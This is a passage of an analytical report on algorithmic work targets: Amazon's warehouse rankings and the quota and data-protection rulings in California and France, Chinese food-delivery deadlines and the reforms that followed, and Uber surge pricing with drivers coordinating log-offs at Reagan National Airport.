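Even if Amazon loses, AB 701's ban on quotas that prevent breaks will be hard to apply to a ranking, because whether bathroom trips put a worker in the slowest 5% depends on how often her colleagues take them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a worker picks 240 items an hour but loses three minutes of each hour to bathroom trips, which reduces her average to 228. If her colleagues take no trips and the cut-off is 230, she falls below it. If they all lose three minutes an hour too, the cut-off drops to 218.5 and she stays above it.

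Disclosure also helps less when the cut-off changes each week. Workers who knew last week's cut-off still would not know how fast they had to work this week, and those just above it might speed up, which would raise the next cut-off.

Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring employers who rank workers to disclose a speed at which nobody will be punished, whatever their rank. Regulators could then check whether that speed leaves enough time for breaks and safe work, as they would with an ordinary quota. Amazon's half-rate condition shows that a ranking can include such a minimum speed, though it would have to stay fixed long enough to prevent a ratchet effect.

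### Other states and Congress

States including New York, Oregon and Washington have adopted laws similar to California's, according to KQED. New York's law, which took effect in June 2023, defines a quota in nearly the same words as AB 701, so the same dispute over rankings could arise there.

California's definition of a quota is also weak on time off task. AB 701 mentions time "categorized as performing tasks or not performing tasks" only in its definition of the speed data that workers can request, so it is less clear that a limit on idle minutes counts as a quota. Minnesota's 2023 law avoids this problem because its definition of a quota includes standards that sort a worker's time this way.

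The proposed federal Warehouse Worker Protection Act, introduced in May 2024, would extend quota protections to warehouse workers nationwide and limit second-by-second tracking. The limits could restrict records of short pauses and timers that restart with every scan. They would not necessarily end rankings, because an employer can rank workers by weekly totals alone. Detailed records can also help workers, for example by showing that a quota left no time for a bathroom trip.

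### The French case

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, examined whether Amazon was entitled to collect and keep such detailed records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Amazon relied on its "legitimate interest" in running its warehouses, which must be weighed against workers' rights. A company must also use no more data than its purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation.

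In December 2023, the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that it found three indicators unlawful:

- "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" flagged periods of ten minutes or more without a scan.
- "Latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

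The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify even very short interruptions. It also found that Amazon had no need to keep every worker's detailed data for 31 days, since managers could use live data to help people and weekly totals to assess them. Part of the fine was for other failings, including poorly secured video surveillance and not giving temporary workers enough information.

The first indicator penalized workers for going too fast. Amazon said it was needed to ensure workers checked items properly, according to Silicon UK. It might also catch batch stowing, in which a worker scans one item repeatedly. In the multitask model's terms, it was a crude attempt to measure care as well as speed. Amazon nevertheless said it would turn this indicator off and raise the threshold for idle-time alerts from 10 minutes to 30. The higher threshold gives workers more slack, but turning off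 the indicator removes a check on rushing.

On 23 December 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, overturned part of the decision. PPC Land, a trade publication that quotes the ruling, reported that the court found all three indicators lawful. The court held that the scanning indicator identified possible errors and did not impose a pace on workers. It considered the idle-time indicator proportionate because only a gap of more than ten minutes between scans triggered it.

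The court described the latency indicator much more narrowly than the CNIL did, as covering only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. This may partly explain why the court and the CNIL reached different conclusions about it.

The French idle-time indicator's ten-minute threshold is more lenient than the American rule that Amazon described in 2020, which added up every gap of more than five minutes. Three nine-minute bathroom trips would not trigger the French indicator, but would have counted as 27 minutes of time off task in the United States. The court's reasoning may therefore not apply to a system that adds up shorter pauses.

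The court agreed with the CNIL that keeping all the indicators for 31 days was unlawful, because Amazon hadn't shown that it needed each of them for that long. It reduced the fine to €15 million, and the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, now lists that amount.

Neither decision limits how fast Amazon can require people to work. The CNIL accepted that the company's high performance targets could justify using scanners. It suggested weekly statistics for each worker as an acceptable way to assess performance, and these would be enough to identify the slowest 5%.

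### Penalties and incentives

If a company profits from a fast pace, a fine deters it only when the fine is likely enough and large enough to outweigh the gain. In 2024, the federal maximum fine for a serious workplace safety violation was just over $16,000, and the maximum for a willful or repeated one was about ten times that. A hypothetical warehouse with 1,000 workers, each working 2,000 hours a year at a cost of $25 an hour, would spend $50 million a year on labour. If they worked 1% more slowly, the employer would need about $500,000 of extra labour a year to handle the same volume. The maximum fine for one serious violation would equal less than 12 days of that extra spending.

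California's fine was much larger in proportion. At the same rate of $2,000 per worker for six months, the invented warehouse would pay $4 million a year, eight times the cost of the 1% slowdown. But Amazon was fined for not providing written notices, which an employer can provide without slowing anyone down. Fines of that size for quotas that prevent breaks would do more to slow the work, but investigators would first have to show that a quota prevented them.

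When the CNIL set its fine, it took into account that the pressure of constant monitoring contributed directly to Amazon's profits and gave it an advantage over competitors. An economist would set a penalty in much the same way, although the only breach in the scanner system itself that was upheld on appeal was keeping data for too long. The final ruling came six years after the CNIL inspected the warehouses in November 2019.

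## Delivery deadlines in Chinese food delivery

A warehouse rate mostly endangers the worker who has to meet it, but a rider hurrying to meet a delivery deadline can also injure other people on the road. The best-documented deadlines are from two Chinese platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. According to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), the two together hold almost 98% of the country's food-delivery market, which has six million riders, most of them on electric bikes and scooters.

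Much of what outsiders know about these deadlines comes from "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", an investigation that the state-owned magazine Renwu published in September 2020. Chuang (2020), a left-wing collective that writes about China, translated it into English. Renwu's reporters spent six months on the story and met about 30 riders, along with station managers, traffic police and sociologists. Riders with bad experiences were probably more willing to talk, so the investigation is better evidence of how the system worked than of how often it caused problems.

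### How the platforms assign orders

When a customer places an order, Meituan's software looks for the closest rider with the most direct route. It usually gives each rider a batch of three to five orders. Five orders mean ten stops, which the rider can make in 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 different sequences, given that each meal has to be collected before it is delivered. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that they optimized for efficiency, customer experience and cost, and that better planning let four riders deliver what had previously taken five. Shorter routes and larger batches can produce savings like these without anyone riding faster.

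When the software can't handle the orders, station managers assign them by hand. Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan delivery station for three years, told Renwu that the software stopped giving riders new orders once they had 12. In heavy rain he could assign more by hand, and a rider might end up with as many as 26. An Ele.me station supervisor said managers did this to keep every rider working at the limit of their speed, not to help them.

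Both stations and riders could be penalized for late deliveries. Full-time riders belonged to a station, which normally kept its share of late orders below 3%. Each year, the worst-performing 10% of stations in a region risked losing their place on the platform, so a manager who tolerated lateness put the station at risk. Part-time gig riders could choose their orders but lost half the fee if they were even a minute late. One Meituan gig rider described a weekly bonus of 220 yuan for 200 orders, provided that 97% were on time. A rider with 200 orders could therefore deliver six late and still get the bonus, but a seventh could cost them all of it.

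### How the permitted times fell

Between 2016 and 2019, Jin received three notices from Meituan telling his station to speed up. They reduced the longest permitted time for a three-kilometre delivery:

| Year | Longest permitted time for 3 km |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 minutes |
| 2017 | 45 minutes |
| 2018 | 38 minutes |

Ele.me riders also got shorter deadlines. In October 2019, a rider in Beijing noticed that the shortest time he had ever been given for a two-kilometre delivery had fallen from 32 minutes to 30. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019.

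Riding three kilometres takes about seven minutes at 25 km/h, the legal limit for electric scooters since 2019. The rest of the 38 minutes has to cover reaching the restaurant, waiting for the food, delivering the other orders in the batch and getting from the street to the customer's door. Riders told Renwu of waiting 10 to 15 minutes for a lift in an office tower, and one waited 40 minutes for a soup. Riders can't shorten these waits, so they make up the time on the road.

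A rider in Shanghai estimated that riding against traffic saved him five minutes per order. Another calculated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day. Since the platforms pay by the order, the second rider would have a reason to break the law even without a deadline.

Some deadlines may have been too short because of how the software measured distance. One rider complained that the app listed an order as five kilometres when it was seven by road. Another rider's screenshot showed the app directing him against traffic for nearly two kilometres. A video blogger who tried the job found that Meituan's app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and estimated her delivery time from that route. The deadline was therefore based on a route that would be illegal to ride.

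### The feedback loop

Renwu also suggested that riders' own data was making them go faster. Riders break traffic rules to meet a deadline, the app records their fast times, and the software uses these times to set a shorter deadline. This would be a ratchet effect in which deadlines get shorter partly because riders break the law.

Suppose a lawful trip takes 30 minutes on average and breaking traffic rules can save at most six minutes. The platform sets each deadline at the recent average time plus two minutes, so the first deadline is 32 minutes. Riders are fined for lateness, so they aim to arrive four minutes early in case a lift is slow.

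| Round | Deadline (minutes) | Average time taken (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 28 |
| 2 | 30 | 26 |
| 3 | 28 | 24 |
| 4 | 26 | 24 |

After the fourth round, the deadline stays at 26 minutes because riders can't go any faster. A rider who obeys the law still needs 30 minutes and is now usually late. Nobody at the company decided that riders should run red lights. The deadline looks reasonable in the data because the average rider meets it with two minutes to spare.

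The deadline falls in this example only because riders leave more spare time than the platform adds to the average. If they had aimed to arrive two minutes early instead of four, the deadline would have stayed at 32 minutes. A harsh fine for lateness makes riders leave more spare time, so it can start the loop even when the first deadline is fair.

The evidence for some parts of the loop is good. Riders, police officers and researchers all describe rule-breaking to meet deadlines, and Jin's notices show that deadlines got shorter. But nobody outside the companies has shown that the software learned from illegally fast trips. Renwu said in a single line that it did. The companies refused to discuss their algorithms with the magazine, and a Meituan engineer called the information a trade secret. A senior engineer had said publicly that Meituan analysed past orders to predict how long restaurants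 would take, so it probably used them to predict travel times too.

The shorter deadlines may also have other causes. Jin's station learned of the cuts, of 15 and 7 minutes, through company notices, which looks more like managers setting a new standard than a model gradually updating itself. In *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, a Hong Kong newspaper column, the accounting professor 黃 (2020) attributed the cuts mainly to machine learning that removed slack, but also to the growing number of riders. With more riders, the nearest one is closer to the restaurant, so delivery times can fall without anyone speeding. The loop probably contributed to the cuts, but we can't tell how much from the public evidence.

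### Meituan's four estimates

Meituan explained its deadlines in September 2021, after regulators had told platforms to relax them. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the company calculates four estimates and uses the longest:

- A machine-learning model makes a prediction from the details of the order and from local supply and demand.
- The "city characteristic protection time" allows for geography, traffic and pandemic controls.
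- The "segment protection time" adds up how long each step usually takes, including the restaurant's preparation.
- The "distance protection time" depends mainly on distance.

Meituan told the news agency AFP that it also includes a buffer. The deadline is therefore the largest of the four estimates plus some extra minutes. If the estimates were 31, 34, 36 and 30 minutes and the buffer were three, the rider would get 39 minutes. If the model learned from speeding riders and lowered its estimate from 31 to 27, the deadline would still be 39 minutes.

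This protects riders if one estimate is unrealistically short, but not if all four shrink together. The segment time is based on how long steps usually take, so it could also fall if the data include trips by riders who run red lights. A distance estimate would stop the loop if it assumed a fixed, lawful speed, but Caixin's account of the disclosure doesn't explain how Meituan converts distance into minutes.

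That autumn, more than a dozen riders told Seow and Zhang, who reported the story for AFP, that little had changed. One of them, Zhuang Zhenhua, said he now had 30 minutes for a two-kilometre order, compared with 40 to 50 previously. Meituan's description and the riders' complaints can both be true, because even the longest of four estimates can be short.

### What the accident figures show

Chengdu's traffic police recorded 196 accidents involving delivery riders in 2018, with 155 people killed or injured, according to Renwu. These figures seem to cover only the first seven months of the year, because the article gives a rate of nearly one accident a day, which matches 196 accidents in seven months. Over a full year, the rate would be about one every two days. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents involving parcel and food delivery in Shanghai in 2017, with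 9 deaths and 134 injuries.

These counts show that the work was dangerous, but not that shorter deadlines made it more so. They don't include the number of riders, orders or kilometres, and the industry was growing quickly. If a city's riders double while accidents rise by half, the accident rate per rider falls. The counts probably also miss many minor accidents, since riders told a researcher interviewed by Renwu that they dealt with small cuts and scrapes themselves instead of claiming insurance. A survey of 1,209 riders mentioned by TechNode found that more than a third had been in an accident, but those accidents could as easily have happened over many years of riding as during a few months of tight deadlines.

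Unsafe scooters add to the danger. None of the riders in Renwu's investigation had a scooter that met the 2019 national standard, and most of the scooters could reach about 40 km/h. One rider rented a scooter with worn brakes and no lights, and held a torch in his mouth at night. Safer scooters might have prevented some of the accidents even with the same deadlines.

Still, the link between the target and the dangerous behaviour is more direct here than in Amazon's warehouses, because riders say they run red lights to beat the timer. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had been in contact with nearly a hundred riders, thought that shrinking delivery times were the most important cause of the growing number of accidents. That judgement is well informed, but measuring the effect would require comparing accident rates among similar riders with longer and shorter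 deadlines.

Some of the harm falls on people who gain nothing from fast delivery. In 2018, an Ele.me rider hurrying along a road closed to scooters hit a prominent Shanghai emergency doctor, who died a month later. Meanwhile, Meituan's cost per delivery order fell by 0.12 yuan in the year to the third quarter of 2019, and its revenue per order rose slightly. Short deadlines seem to have served the company's goals while other people bore the harm from crashes, so this is more an externality than a case of a metric working against the firm that chose it.

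### How riders get around the timer

Some riders tap "delivered" while they are still waiting for the lift. The order then counts as on time, although the customer doesn't have the food yet. A rider in Gansu province said that Meituan could fine a rider 500 yuan for this if the customer complained. Early marking is gaming in the strict sense, and it may also hurt other riders. If a rider needs 38 minutes but taps the button after 30, the recorded time is eight minutes too short, and software that learns from recorded times would underestimate how long deliveries to that building take.

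A rider in Guizhou said Ele.me had a better solution. Riders could press a "report" button when they reached the building, then mark the order complete after handing over the food. The platform could then excuse the wait and still record the true delivery time.

Other workarounds depend on persuading other people. Riders bring cigarettes to slow restaurants to move their orders up the queue. One rider asks customers on the 14th floor to walk down seven flights while he climbs the other seven. The gig workers whom Kumar and Narayanan interviewed in India likewise saw people behind the app's decisions. Chinese riders had less success with the platform itself. Jin said they often asked it to remove bad ratings that were really the restaurant's fault, and that it never agreed.

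Riders also worked around police enforcement. In Shanghai's Pudong district, riders had to wear a vest with an electronic identity tag. Going without one carried 12 penalty points, compared with 6 for running a red light and 3 for riding against the traffic. At 36 points a rider could lose their registration or their job. When Renwu's reporters counted riders on one avenue, more than 70% wore the vest when police patrols were frequent, but far fewer did after dark. Some riders wore the vest but still broke the traffic rules, which carried fewer points than going without it.

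### The first corrections

The day after Renwu's article appeared, Meituan announced eight minutes of flexible time for riders, and Ele.me gave customers a button to offer a few extra minutes. Critics objected that Ele.me was leaving the problem to its customers. Customers had also grown used to speed. One man in Shanghai told Renwu that his meals used to take 45 minutes and now usually took 26. When one took over 30, he said, he called the rider five times. If only one platform relaxed its deadlines, it risked losing such customers to its rival, which is a good reason for a rule that binds every platform.

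As Sheehan and Du explain, seven government bodies issued guidance in July 2021 telling food-delivery platforms to assign and assess deliveries with a "moderate algorithm" that balances several factors and loosens time limits, rather than the "strictest algorithm." Separate guidance that month, which Pekingnology's *(New) labor rules for gig workers & Big Tech in China* translates in full, covered platform workers more broadly, including ride-hailing and truck drivers.

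A moderate deadline is better than one based on the fastest riders, but if most riders break traffic rules, even a typical delivery time is too short for someone who obeys them. The platform in the invented example above based its deadlines only on the average.

China's regulation on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, also covers software that dispatches workers. It includes a vaguely worded requirement that platforms protect workers' pay and rest, and it requires them to file descriptions of their algorithms in a public registry. In their entries, Meituan says it uses the longest of four time estimates, and Ele.me says it doesn't use the minimum delivery time. An employee at one of the companies confirmed to Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. The registry descriptions are too general to show how many minutes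 riders gained. China Labour Bulletin's *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), a labour-rights group's study of the industry, calls official regulation since 2021 late and the companies' response passive.

### Log-offs and points

The next reforms dealt with long hours and fines. Official guidelines called for apps to remind workers to rest once they exceeded agreed hours, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *China introduces new guidelines for online platforms*. In 2024, Ele.me introduced a national rest policy and Meituan began testing compulsory log-offs. TechNode reported that Meituan's app first prompts tired riders to rest. If they continue past a further limit, they can finish a delivery they have already started but get no new orders until the next day.

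Log-offs should reduce accidents caused by exhaustion, but they don't change the deadlines. They could even make riders hurry more, because a rider who used to deliver 60 orders in 12 hours has to deliver six an hour instead of five to earn the same in ten. Riders can also avoid a limit on one app by switching to another.

In 2025, the platforms began replacing fines for lateness with points. Ele.me, now called Taobao Instant Commerce, signed an agreement on its algorithms with representatives of Shanghai's riders that April. *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (Li, 2025) describes a "service score" that rises when a rider delivers on time and falls when they are late. Taobao had introduced the score in dozens of cities, Meituan was testing a similar system in more than 70, and JD.com had announced one for 25.

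Losing points hurts riders less than losing half a fee, but their earnings still depend partly on being on time. In the invented example, a milder penalty that persuaded riders to keep two minutes spare instead of four would stop the deadline falling, but wouldn't restore the minutes already lost. For the deadline to rise, riders would have to keep less than two minutes spare, or the platform would have to add more time.

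Li reports that traffic violations and accidents have fallen since Taobao introduced its new algorithm, but gives no figures. An officer in Shanghai's traffic police, which took part in the reform, said that the old algorithm had led riders to run red lights and ride against the traffic. This supports changing the algorithm but is not evidence that the change worked.

In May 2026, the state-owned China Daily reported that platforms had removed late-delivery penalties earlier that year. The article, *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026), relies on Li Xincang, a Meituan rider who leads a team of more than 110. He said riders now get six or seven orders at a time, compared with up to 12 in the past, and that the danger of accidents had fallen significantly. Li has seen the changes up close, but he is one team leader at one company and gives no accident count.

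The change may also have been incomplete. In August 2026, Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) still described riders as facing a penalty for late orders, which might mean lost points or fines that were still in place. Fines for other reasons continued. That October, 财经杂志's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026) described a rider in Henan province who reached a restaurant, found that it didn't accept delivery orders, and cancelled the order. The platform fined him 50 yuan and rejected his appeal.

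### Pausing the timer at red lights

On 13 August 2026, Meituan, Taobao and JD.com agreed to a set of changes after talks in Beijing with couriers, academics and lawmakers, according to a statement by the city's market regulator reported in MLex's *China food-delivery giants ease algorithmic strain on riders amid regulatory push* (2026). The most important change extends riders' deadlines by the time they spend at red lights.

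Meituan previously estimated waits at red lights from older data. Sixth Tone reports that Meituan's new system combines live traffic-light data from the authorities with the rider's location, direction and route. When a rider stops at a light, the app counts down to green, records the wait, and then extends the deadline.

Extending the deadline by the time a rider spends waiting at red lights removes the deadline's incentive to run them. Let D be the original deadline, T the delivery time without stops, and w the wait at the lights. A rider who runs the lights has D − T minutes to spare, and one who stops has (D + w) − (T + w), which is also D − T.

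Stopping at red lights still costs riders money because they are paid by the order. If a rider averages 15 minutes per order, waiting two more minutes at red lights on each one cuts the hourly total from 4 orders to about 3.5. Speeding and riding against traffic also still help riders beat the timer. The reform is therefore well aimed at red-light running, but it leaves much of the pressure on riders in place.

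The platforms also promised to give riders more time in bad weather and not to lower their service scores when a restaurant causes the delay. They changed the arrival time shown to customers, which riders had long complained was earlier than their own deadline, in one case by ten minutes. The new estimate is based on an average speed of at most 15 km/h, which allows at least 12 minutes for a three-kilometre ride.

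The trial of the new timer began in Suzhou on 31 July, in parts of Beijing on 13 August, and in Wuxi and Qingdao on 17 August. Meituan was considering more than 20 other cities and expected to cover over a million riders by the end of the year. Because cities started at different times, researchers could compare accidents per million deliveries in cities with and without the timer, but no such comparison appears to be public. A rider in Suzhou told Chinese media that riders would no longer need to run red lights, but he said this only weeks after the trial began.

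### The draft national rules

On 8 October 2026, China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security published draft rules on the rights of platform workers and invited comments until 8 November. They would be the first ministry-level rules to extend labour law to people whom platforms manage but don't formally employ, according to Xinhua's *China proposes new labor protections for gig workers* (2026).

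Article 28 addresses the feedback loop directly. The journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？* that it would forbid platforms from using markedly abnormal data, or data from rule-breaking, in the standards they apply to workers generally. In the invented example, a platform that ignored illegally fast trips would keep its average at 30 minutes and its deadline at 32. Article 28 shows that officials consider the problem real enough to legislate against, though it doesn't prove that platforms have used such trips to set deadlines.

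Learning delivery times only from lawful trips may be hard. Platforms would have to identify the trips on which riders broke traffic rules. They have location data, and live traffic-light data should help them detect riders who run red lights. But a rider in Shanghai told Renwu that he rode against the traffic on almost every order. Where most riders do that, few lawful trips remain to learn from. A platform would then do better to calculate the delivery time from the legal route and a safe speed.

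The draft would also require a person to review decisions to ban an account, stop sending a worker orders or demand a large payment, except in major public emergencies. *新就业形态劳动者权益保障新规回应哪些关切* (张, 2026) reports that companies would have to have a person answer complaints about pay, hours, ratings or bans within 48 hours, and that the draft bans the abuse of fines and requires suitable rest after four hours of continuous work. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026) reports that targets and incentives must not encourage excessive work. This provision could apply to the bonuses for 200 orders a week, which a ban on late fines would not affect.

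Scholars quoted by 刘 want more precise standards, including when a rider may refuse an order without penalty and how to correct a wrong distance. They also want platforms to account for closed roads and real travel distances. Analysts cited in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warn that financial pressures and weak enforcement could limit the effect of the rules. If longer deadlines mean that a rider delivers fewer orders an hour, the rider must either earn less or be paid more per order.

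In June 2026, days after China voted for an international convention on platform work, Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises* argued that official pledges are not enough. Riders have little power to press for longer deadlines themselves. A single rider who slows down to obey the law loses points or pay and barely changes the average, but riders acting together could refuse a deadline that none of them can lawfully meet. Taobao says it consults rider representatives across the country, but Sheehan and Du report that police detained delivery workers who tried to organize strikes on their own.

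## Uber's dispatch and pricing algorithms and how drivers respond

Uber decides which trips to offer its drivers and what each trip pays. Drivers choose when to be online and which offers to take, and they have no set work rate or delivery deadline, so the company steers them mostly with prices and rewards. Some drivers have found ways to push the prices up.

### How Uber assigns trips

Uber at first gave each request to the closest available driver. It now collects requests into a batch for a few seconds, then pairs passengers and drivers to reduce the average wait. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* includes an example with two passengers. If the first to request gets the closest car, one waits two minutes and the other nine. With batching, each waits four minutes, so the total falls from 11 minutes to 8. The software also accounts for traffic, the type of car and airport queues.

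The example includes only passengers' waiting time. Uber says better matching also gives drivers less downtime between trips, which is plausible when a short pickup replaces a long one. But shorter pickups don't help a driver who gets no offer.

Drivers can decline offers, but Uber tracks how often they do. Uber's *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates* defines the acceptance rate as the share of a driver's last 100 "exclusive" requests, those sent to only one driver, that the driver accepted. Letting a request time out counts as declining it. The cancellation rate is the share of the last 100 accepted trips that the driver then cancelled, and Uber tries to exclude cancellations that weren't the driver's fault.

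Both rates affect a driver's status in Uber Pro, a rewards programme whose rules vary by city. Drivers with higher status can earn 5% more on eligible trips, get more exclusive requests, and have priority when several drivers want the same trip. A cancellation rate above 4% stops a driver from reaching a higher status. If the rate goes above 10%, Uber withdraws the rewards immediately and restores them only when the rate is back to 4% or below. To get the rewards back, a driver with 11 cancellations in the last 100 trips has to wait for seven of them to drop out of the count, which could take as many as 96 trips without another cancellation.

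A driver who declines too many trips can miss out on the extra 5% and on some future offers. An Uber spokesperson quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers protest Uber's black box fare system* said that drivers "aren't punished for turning down trips", but in the multitask model, withholding a bonus has the same effect on a worker's choices as a fine.

### How surge pricing works

Uber sets surge prices separately for each small area of a city and updates them frequently. It also uses forecasts and sometimes caps the prices, for example in a major emergency. Some passengers wait for the surge to end before travelling. Drivers see the busy areas on a coloured map. Uber's *How surge pricing works* explains that drivers see the surge as a multiplier, an extra sum or part of a total fare, depending on the city.

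There is good evidence that surge pricing moves drivers to where passengers need them. The surge map once failed for some drivers in ten cities, and *Surge pricing moves Uber's driver-partners*, a study published by Uber, compared them with drivers who could still see it. Seeing the map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to go and raised their revenue on surged trips by up to 70%. Uber has an interest in the result, but the comparison is fairer than one the company had planned because the outage was accidental.

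Uber also points to Las Vegas, where a ban on surge pricing in 2020 made its service much less reliable until the governor created an exemption. That is weaker evidence because the ban was part of the city's response to Covid-19, when drivers had other reasons to stay at home.

How a surge raises fares affects which trips drivers want. If it doubles every fare, a driver gets an extra $10 on a $10 trip and $50 on a $50 trip. Surges end quickly, so a driver who accepts the short trip may miss a long one at double pay. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) points out that drivers who pick trips strategically earn more at the expense of other drivers, who get the rejected requests, and that passengers may wait longer. A flat surge of $10 on every trip would give drivers less reason to hold out for long ones.

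### When it pays to go offline

The software treats the number of drivers online as the supply of drivers. That number is a proxy for how many people are ready to drive, and drivers can lower it by switching off their apps. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, worked out when this pays. They split Uber's fare into two parts:

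p = p_base + p_surge(D, S)

The base cost is a fixed fee plus charges for the trip's duration and distance. The surge fee depends on demand (D, the number of customers) and supply (S, the number of drivers online). In the simplest model, the surge fee is zero when S is at least D. Otherwise it is M(D − S)/D, where M is the maximum fee, which applies when no drivers are online.

Two drivers compete for an average of D customers, where D is between one and two. If both stay online, they share the customers at the base fare. If one goes offline, the fare rises and the other driver is sure to get a customer at the higher fare. The offline driver then returns and has a D − 1 chance of getting a second customer. If both go offline, the fare rises by the maximum amount, M, and both return to share the customers before the software lowers it.

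Suppose the base fare is $20, M is $10, and a higher fare doesn't put anyone off. Each driver can then expect to earn:

| Customers (D) | Both online | Offline, other online | Online, other offline | Both offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $12.00 | $4.33 | $21.67 | $18.00 |
| 1.6 | $16.00 | $14.25 | $23.75 | $24.00 |
| 1.8 | $18.00 | $19.56 | $24.44 | $27.00 |

With two drivers and 1.2 customers, the drivers would earn more by going offline together, but each does better by staying online whatever the other does, so both stay online. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With 1.6 customers, each driver does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust. With 1.8, each does better offline whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. Customers never outnumber drivers in these cases, so the shortage comes entirely from drivers going offline.

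The incentive shrinks when higher fares drive customers away. If each extra dollar drives away a fraction δ of them, two drivers who go offline together earn D(1 − δM)(20 + M) in total, instead of 20D. The difference is D·M·[1 − δ(20 + M)], so they gain only if δ is below 1/(20 + M). If M is $10, the gain disappears once each extra dollar drives away more than about 3.3% of customers. Schröder and colleagues therefore suggest better public transport as a remedy, since passengers who can take a train instead are quicker to refuse a high fare.

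They also warn that a lower cap on the surge fee may not help. Suppose there are two customers on average and each extra dollar puts off 1.5% of them. With a $20 cap, a driver whose colleague is offline earns $30 by staying online and $28 by going offline too, so only one driver goes offline. With a $10 cap, that driver earns $25 online and $25.50 offline, so both go offline. The fare is $30 either way.

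*Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms (2022)* describes a repeating pattern in models with more drivers, who go offline together, return when the fare has risen, and leave again when their return has pushed it down. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory (2026)*, which reviews this research, mentions a minimum price, a bonus, and a freeze period as remedies. A rule that kept drivers from returning immediately would target the step that makes the tactic profitable. The review also notes that the theoretical models assume drivers know the pricing rule and respond to it with perfect rationality, which real drivers may not.

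### Reagan National Airport

In May 2019, the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, DC, were switching off their apps together to raise fares. A summary in the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library describes 120 to 150 drivers waiting in a parking lot and switching off their apps for a minute or two, several times a night. One driver quoted in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) said that everyone went offline five minutes before a plane landed, then came back online after the fare had risen by $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

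The drivers said they did it because their pay was too low and the company took 35% to 40% of the fare. Lyft warned that drivers could lose their accounts for it. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, defended the tactic. Drivers described it on camera, so there is little doubt that it happened.

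Schröder and colleagues examined Uber's prices for trips from the airport on 4 June, a few weeks after the report. Surges that traffic didn't explain kept recurring during the evening. To estimate demand, they counted the seats on arriving planes. Between 8 pm and 2 am they found no apparent correlation between seats and the surge fee, even after allowing for the time passengers took to reach the exit. Seats are a rough measure, since some planes land half empty. Uber had capped the fee by then, so the surges all peaked at the same level, but their recurrence suggests that the cap had not stopped the drivers.

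The researchers then looked for the same pattern elsewhere, collecting about 28 million price estimates between 31 May and 25 June 2019 for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Of the routes, 63 started at airports, 23 at convention centres, 12 at train stations and 39 elsewhere in cities. For each route, they separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from fast ones, which come from the surge fee. They then picked out routes where the fast changes were large and frequent, as at Reagan National.

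Several routes matched, including ones in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. But the researchers acknowledge that price data alone can't show that drivers caused these surges. A concert could produce a short surge, and the software could produce a series of them by itself if each rise in price attracts too many drivers and each fall sends too many away. The study has only one confirmed case to compare the others with, so the matches are worth investigating but don't show how many places have drivers who coordinate.

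Most of the other evidence of log-offs outside Washington is anecdotal. Siegal (2019), in *Uber drivers are reportedly manipulating the app to create artificial surge pricing*, reports that after its first story, WJLA heard from passengers around the country and found videos of drivers discussing the tactic. Uber told the station that log-offs are hard to identify at airports because prices there also surge naturally.

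### Can drivers coordinate in a large city?

Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson had found drivers discussing log-offs two years earlier, when they interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from UberPeople, an online forum. In an exchange quoted by the University of Warwick, one driver told others to stay logged off until the surge, and added that it happened every week. Other drivers described accepting one passenger on Uber's shared-ride service and then logging off to avoid a detour for a second. Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, interpret such tactics as ways for drivers to regain autonomy from the system.

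Forum posts are good evidence that drivers discussed log-offs and wanted them to work, but weaker evidence that fares rose as a result. Zalmanson was cautious about this in 2019, telling Youn that the team had found "some incidents" in which drivers tried to coordinate.

Sekani Wright, an experienced driver in Los Angeles, dismissed the study in a column called *Your Private Driver*. Wright had never seen more than a few dozen drivers commit to a log-off, in a city with thousands available at any time. Many drivers work only a few hours a week and don't want to spend them waiting. Wright argued that if a log-off raised fares, drivers outside the group would take the customers, some passengers would wait, and the surge would end when the group came back online.

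Wright's objection is persuasive for a whole city, where 36 drivers are about 1% of 3,000, too few to create a shortage. But surge prices depend on conditions in a small area, so the number of drivers nearby matters more. In a parking lot with 130 drivers, 36 would be more than a quarter. The drivers there can also see who has broken the agreement, and an airport queue makes it harder for outsiders to take the waiting passengers. Coordinated log-offs are therefore plausible at airports and similar places, but much less so across a whole city.

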